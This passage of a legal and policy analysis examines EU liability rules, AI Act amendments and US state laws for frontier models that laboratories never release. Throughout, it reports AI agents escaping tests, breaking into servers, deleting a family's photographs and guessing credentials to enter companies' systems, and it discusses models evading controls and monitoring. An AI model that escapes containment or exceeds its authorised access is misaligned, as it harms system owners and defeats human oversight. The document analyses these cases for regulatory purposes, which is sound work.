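The Product Liability Directive covers the kind of loss suffered by a family whose photographs the agents deleted. The laboratory would answer that it never marketed the model or put it into service. The family could argue that the model was first used in the Union when the agents ran on a server in Munich, and that the definition of putting into service doesn't require the manufacturer to have intended that use.

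This argument is stronger than the equivalent one under the AI Act because it does not require a supply. But the family would still have to persuade a court that an escape is a "use" in the course of a commercial activity, and the laboratory would probably win. The family might do better to claim against the hosting company for failing to keep backups.

#### The authorities

A Munich prosecutor has jurisdiction because the servers are in Munich, but would need to find a person who intended the attack or, under German law, knowingly accepted it.

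If the agents reached personal data, the hosting company in Munich must tell the customers who control that data, and those customers may have to notify the data protection authority. The company probably also has to report the incident under NIS2. Though it was the victim, it therefore has clearer reporting duties than the laboratory in Oregon.

The laboratory would have to report under NIS2 only if it offered a covered service in Europe and the escape counted as an incident in its own network. An authority could fine it under the GDPR only by showing that the laboratory was responsible for processing the personal data its agents took, and that the processing had one of the required links to the EU. Both would be difficult to show on these facts.

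If agents running on a model already sold in Europe took part, the family would have a much stronger product liability claim, and the AI Office could investigate under Article 55. The hosting company would still have to prove fault.

### The AI Liability Directive and the calls to revive it

In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims like the Munich company's easier. It would have kept national fault rules but changed how claimants prove their case. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes reduced evidentiary requirements and powers for courts to request evidence. Both businesses and individuals could have used the directive.

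It would have given the Munich company only limited help. Its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, and a research agent in a hacking test is not normally high-risk. Courts could have presumed that the laboratory's fault caused the agents' behaviour, but generally only after the company had established that fault, which is the hardest part of the claim.

Governments could not agree on the proposal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and a spokesperson confirmed the decision that July (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* records that the committee decided in December not to challenge the withdrawal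 in court.

Some critics had wanted a stronger law. The law professor Noto La Diega thinks making claims easier to prove is not enough when language models behave unpredictably and people rely on autonomous agents, and suggests moving towards strict liability, which requires no fault. A study for the European Parliament reached a similar conclusion in July 2025. Under its proposal, companies could not defend themselves by showing that they had been careful or that the AI had acted autonomously, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The study limits its proposal to high-risk systems. Without that limit, the proposal would remove the laboratory's best defence in the Munich case.

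The escapes of summer 2026 reopened the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament have identified gaps that leave European businesses without full protection when large AI companies' experiments cause harm. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, repeatedly said at the Dublin summit that the AI Act was enough.

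In Parliament on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, defended it. According to Soares, he said the Commission had supported the directive, but governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

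Síkela's political argument is stronger than his legal one. Reviving a proposal that governments refused to pass would achieve little unless some of them have changed their minds. But a European company harmed by an unreleased model could not get compensation under the two laws he named. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that fines can punish a violation without compensating the victim.

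Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, objected that Europe already has a full rulebook and that its developers are falling behind. Strict liability could also discourage laboratories from testing models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting liability to damage an agent causes outside the test environment.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, came closest to addressing the Munich case. She wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Either could cover an unreleased model if liability depended on the damage or the model's capabilities rather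 than on a sale.

A member state could act before the EU does. The Product Liability Directive prevents countries from giving individuals different protection against defective products, but it leaves liability on other grounds to national law. Germany therefore seems free to make AI laboratories strictly liable for damage their agents do to businesses' computers.

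## Proposals to extend the Act to training and internal use

Virkkunen calls the existing rules adequate, but others in and around the EU institutions want closer supervision of models that laboratories never release. Jahangir reported that scientific advisers called in October 2026 for stronger oversight of AI models built for internal use. By then Google had disclosed a testing incident of its own, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, partly by guessing credentials it treated as within the scope of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

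*The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 16 November), a joint statement by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, calls for regulation to evolve with the technology and warns against weakening existing law. In late September, the New York Times reported that President von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation and were worried about the economic cost if other countries did not follow (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

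If they do decide to act, they have five legal routes, here from quickest to slowest:

| Route | Who decides | What it could cover | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Guidelines | The Commission | Internal use in the EU | Training; use outside the EU |
| Revised Code of Practice | The AI Office, the drafters and the companies that sign | Signatories' reports on internal models | Companies that don't sign |
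| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Powerful models below the compute threshold | Models never released |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and governments, on a Commission proposal | Training and internal use | Laboratories with no link to the EU |
| Separate law or treaty | Parliament and governments, or the states that join | Possibly all of these | Countries that stay out |

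### Revised Guidelines

The Commission can rewrite the Guidelines without a vote in Parliament. The most useful change would be to add one example to its list of ways to place a model on the market: including a systemic-risk model in a system that staff in the EU use, however trivial the use. The Commission took this position in December 2024. It could also define which internal processes are "essential" and say whether a small distilled model and its unreleased parent count as one model.

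Pistillo and Andrš have worked out much of the legal argument. Andrš considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help. The idea of covering internal models seems to have been discussed in Brussels before the October call. A legal commentary on 虎嗅 from early September cites a Euractiv report that labs' internal models might soon fall under the EU's safety rules.

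New Guidelines would settle how the AI Office treats the forty engineers in Dublin and make it harder for a company to say later that it had misunderstood the rules. But they can't change the definition of a provider or remove the pre-market exclusion. They also wouldn't affect a model that stays in California, and the Court of Justice could still reject the Commission's reading.

### A revised Code of Practice

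The AI Office can start a revision of the Code, but companies choose whether to sign the result. Signatories now submit a Model Report before they place a model on the market. The obvious change would be to ask for a shorter report earlier, before a company gives an unreleased model to most of its staff or lets it run long research projects without supervision.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a different revision, under which the AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make value judgements, and make companies explain what they decided at each. Her first example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but another company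 could count the same refusal as a failure and report a safer-looking model. A common list would let the AI Office compare the two, though it would not bring any new model under the Act.

The AI Office is also considering closer access for outside experts. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent experts work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The topics include whether these experts should see training data, logs of internal deployment and the internal-only models that are hard to cover under the Act. The workshop will also cover the grounds on which a company may redact or delay the experts' findings.

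According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI laboratories. If the team members were public officials, they would presumably answer to the EU, whereas an evaluator invited by the company depends on it for access. The Act already lets the Commission evaluate models, itself or through independent experts it appoints, but only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. A permanent team in San Francisco would need the company's consent, and probably the US government's.

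A company can quickly change its position on outside evaluation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. A revised Code would make such promises more uniform, but any company could still decline to sign it.

### A delegated act

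The Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold, add other indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating individual models. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

This route suits the company that reaches the frontier with 8 × 10^24 operations and currently has no duty to notify anyone. The Commission could make a high score on a test of AI research ability a second trigger for notification. A company can only measure this score once it has a model to test, so the notice would arrive later than one based on planned compute. The Commission could also add a criterion for how much of its developer's research a model carries out, which would be more relevant to internal models than the number of users.

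The drafters of the Code's safety chapter have already asked for an updated threshold. But a new trigger or criterion would not bring an unreleased model within the Act. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law, and whether the Act applies before release is surely essential.

### Amending the Act

Only the Commission can formally propose an amendment, although Parliament can ask it to. Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Omnibus took about eight months, but it mostly postponed or simplified duties, which is easier to agree on than adding them.

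Lawmakers could choose among changes of very different size:

- **Move the integration rule into Article 3.** This would turn the contested sentence of Recital 97 into binding law. A model would count as placed on the market once its developer put a system containing it into service in the EU.
- **Extend "putting into service" to models.** A developer would then have duties for a model it used itself in the EU, even in an automated pipeline that nobody would call a system.
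- **Start the risk duties with training.** This requires changes to the definition of a provider in Article 3(3), the pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) and the research carve-out in Article 3(63). Changing only one of them would leave a developer with the other two as defences.
- **Add near misses to the definition of a serious incident.** An escape that an on-call team stopped in time would become reportable.

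The 虎嗅 commentary predicts that laws will develop a category of "quasi-provider" for companies training or testing a model. These companies would have to monitor the model's reasoning, isolate their test networks in two layers and report security incidents. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement supports incident reporting by calling for learning from near misses as well as failures.

Members of Parliament have mostly asked for things other than extending the Act to training and internal use. Several want to revive liability rules. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German conservative, told Politico that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. In November the research institutes The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, joined by two members of Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The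 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they asked the Commission to use its existing powers fully, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check what companies declare about compute and test results.

In 2026, it may be better to ask for stronger enforcement of the current Act than for an extension. Reopening the Act would also let its opponents propose deletions, and stricter duties are of little use to an office that can't verify compliance with the current ones. But stronger enforcement won't extend the Act to a model that was never on the market.

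### A separate law or a treaty

The EU could instead write a law for AI laboratories, as it has for laboratories that do genetic engineering. Directive 2009/41 governs work with genetically modified micro-organisms in closed facilities, while another directive governs their release and sale. A laboratory must assess the risks, apply containment measures, report accidents, and notify the authorities before it first uses a building for such work. These duties apply whether or not it plans to sell anything. The directive would be a ready model for the Commission, which compares an escaped AI agent to a virus that gets out of a laboratory.

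Soares reports that in Parliament's October debate, Voss called for an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with incident notification, liability and mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market. The testing requirement would have the same gap as the Act, because a model for internal use never enters the market. Inspections and incident notification could also cover internal use. AI inspectors could count chips, much as nuclear inspectors weigh and seal uranium, but it is much harder to establish what the chips have been computing.

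Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, wants a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that includes the United States and China. In October, Parliament's constitutional affairs committee backed an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. The November open letter supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Finland and Norway lead another initiative, which calls for a body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it, and the EU backs it.

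Of the listed proposals, only a treaty could fully cover American and Chinese laboratories, and it would need both governments to join. The US government has opposed international regulation. According to Uuk's summary of Financial Times reporting, the EU hopes that President Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make an agreement more likely.

### What American states already require

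California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is an example of a law that explicitly mentions internal use. It applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the developer releases the model. The total includes later fine-tuning and other retraining.

The main duties on internal use bind developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The provision Pistillo quotes, on catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of frontier models, works indirectly by requiring the company to publish a framework for assessing and managing this risk, and then follow it. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. It does not have to publish a transparency report on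 a new model until it makes the model available to someone else.

California's law has two weaknesses that Europe would not want to copy. Its threshold is ten times the EU's, so a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations without being covered. Its duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not be reportable in California either.

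New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, so it should cover internal use similarly. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois passed its law in July 2026. According to 虎嗅, the Illinois law expressly lists development as a trigger and requires annual third-party audits, although its main disclosure duties, like California's, begin with deployment.

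These laws weaken the claim that duties before release are unworkable, since the same companies already have to meet some of them. But the laws don't show that the duties are effective. California lets each company set most of its own standards, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier laboratory.

### A sample amendment

A European version could borrow California's starting point, use the EU's lower threshold and say clearly which companies have enough connection to Europe. In plain words:

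1. A company that trains a general-purpose AI model above the compute threshold, or has one trained, must notify the AI Office in advance. It must also meet the Article 55 duties from the start of the main training run, whether or not it plans to release the model.
2. This applies if the company trains or uses the model in the EU, or if its group already supplies general-purpose AI models on the EU market.
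3. The exclusions for research and development do not remove these duties. The company need not publish anything about the model before release.
4. If an unreleased model of this size seriously damages computer systems in the EU, its developer must report this to the AI Office within five days, wherever the developer is.

Suppose an American company trains a model in California using 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Only its researchers there use the model, and they use it to write training code for a successor. The company sells an older model in Europe.

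Today the Act probably imposes no duties for the new model. SB 53 doesn't cover it either, since its threshold is about eight times higher. The amendment would cover the model because the company sells in Europe. The company would have to notify the AI Office before training, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights and report serious incidents. If it ignored these duties, the AI Office could fine it and collect the fine from its European business. The AI Office still could not order it to stop training, because the amendment adds no such power.

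Now suppose the company sells nothing in Europe. The amendment would impose no duties on it during training or internal use. If the model broke into the hospital network in Vienna, the company would have to report the attack, but the AI Office would have few ways to penalize it for failing to do so.

That gap is deliberate, because without a required link to the EU, the EU would be claiming to supervise every large training run in the world. It would find the same claim hard to accept from others, for example if the Chinese government told Mistral to register a training run near Paris that had nothing to do with China.

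The wording also leaves a loophole, because a research company with no sales could train the model and license its discoveries to an independent company that sells in Europe. To close it, lawmakers would need a rule that covers contracts as well as corporate groups, and they would have to avoid catching every university that licenses a patent.

### Whether the EU has the power

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to improve the internal market. A company could argue that Article 114 does not cover a model nobody sells, because such a model has no connection to a market.

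It would rely on a judgment from 2000, in which the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising. The Court held that the internal-market power is not a general power to regulate. Banning advertisements on hotel ashtrays and café parasols, for example, did nothing to help trade between countries.

The EU has used Article 114 to regulate laboratories before. Its 2010 directive on animal experiments, which is based on that article, requires advance approval of each research project and regular inspections, some without warning, whether or not the research leads to a product. The justification was that different national rules distorted competition between laboratories and the companies that rely on them.

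The Court also held in 2003 that a law with a proper internal-market basis may cover situations that have no link of their own to cross-border trade. In 2002 it had upheld tar limits on cigarettes made in the EU solely for export, because they might be brought back into the EU illegally and undermine the rules for cigarettes sold there. A laboratory's secret model can affect the EU market too, by producing the code or training data for the next model on sale.

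The comparison with animal experiments is flawed in one respect, because member states already had differing rules on those, whereas there is little sign yet of national laws on training frontier models. The Court accepts laws that prevent future obstacles to trade only if those obstacles are likely. If Germany or France adopted its own rules for AI laboratories, the EU's case would immediately be stronger.

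For training inside the EU, the amendment therefore has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. The rule for California is more vulnerable. Its best precedent is a 2011 judgment on aviation, in which the Court let the EU charge airlines for the emissions of whole flights to and from European airports, including the parts over other countries. Airlines that chose to land in Europe accepted its conditions. A laboratory that sells models in Europe makes a similar choice, but its secret model stays in California, whereas the planes entered the EU.

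A law based on another power would avoid some of this argument. The directive on genetically modified micro-organisms rests on the EU's environmental power, which includes protecting human health. That power might support duties for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it would be much harder to use for a model that breaks into computers. Using the treaty's general reserve power, in Article 352, requires every government to agree.

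### Freedom of research

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be free of constraint, but Article 52 allows proportionate limits set by law. A requirement to notify an authority of a training run would restrict research far less than the prior approval already required for animal experiments.

The rules would also cover few academic projects, because few universities can afford 10^25 operations. A doctoral student could still study deception in a small model. The objection is stronger against Article 55 itself. Requiring state-of-the-art tests and strong security throughout a publicly funded training run could take a large share of its budget, and a rule written for companies with billions in revenue may not suit a national research institute. Lawmakers could let such projects rely on testing by a public body, but should still require them to secure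 the weights, because the risk of theft doesn't depend on who paid for the training.

### Enforcing the rule outside the EU

Europe's experience with Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, is discouraging. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have together fined it about €90 million. Clearview disputes that European law applies to it, and because it has no office or customers in the EU, the authorities have had little to seize.

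Most frontier laboratories do have European customers, staff and bank accounts, which is why the sample amendment ties the duty to existing sales. A fine based on worldwide turnover matters to a company that earns part of that turnover in Europe. The AI Office could not inspect a site in California, though, so it would have to rely on documents and remote access. A US government that dislikes foreign regulation of American companies could discourage a laboratory from providing either.

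### Moving the work or withholding products

An obligation that applied only to training inside the EU would mostly burden European developers, because an American company could easily avoid it by keeping its training in the United States, while Mistral could hardly move its whole business. Also covering foreign companies that sell in Europe would answer part of Kokalari's objection about competitiveness, because competitors in the same market would follow the same rule.

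It also gives those companies a reason to stay away. The threat is credible, at least for individual products. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Leaving Europe entirely would be far more expensive, and a company that has signed the Code already does much of what the amendment would require. A young laboratory with few European customers is more likely to stay away. It might postpone its first European sale for as long as its internal research was worth more than the revenue. Exempting companies below a minimum level of European sales from the foreign-training rule would remove that incentive, but the rule would then not cover the laboratory.

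### How the AI Office would find out

A duty to notify works only if companies comply or fear discovery, and a secret training run is hard to detect from outside. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would draw roughly 14 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres use more, so its electricity use would not reveal the training run.

The AI Office currently gets most of its information by requesting it from companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment and what each company had changed as a result. Asking about every instance keeps a company from leaving out incidents it considers minor, but the questions went to companies that were already in the news.

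The panel's 60 experts could also use their power to send formal alerts to the AI Office. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Several members come from organisations that test frontier models. They may hear about an unreleased model early, but confidentiality agreements could stop them from sharing what they know.

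Other sources would have to supply the remaining information. Cloud companies could report customers who rent enough chips for a training run above the threshold, though this would miss laboratories with their own data centres. Embedded evaluators could compare a company's declarations with its internal logs. Employees can report a breach, and they would recognise one much more easily under a clear duty to notify than under Recital 97.

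Extending the Act would also require checking that developers comply. The AI Office's small safety unit could follow up a tip about one undeclared model, but it could not audit the compute records of every large developer. The AI Office would depend on what American authorities chose to share about a laboratory with no European business. The internal-use summaries that SB 53 requires go to an office in California, which has no duty to forward them to the AI Office.
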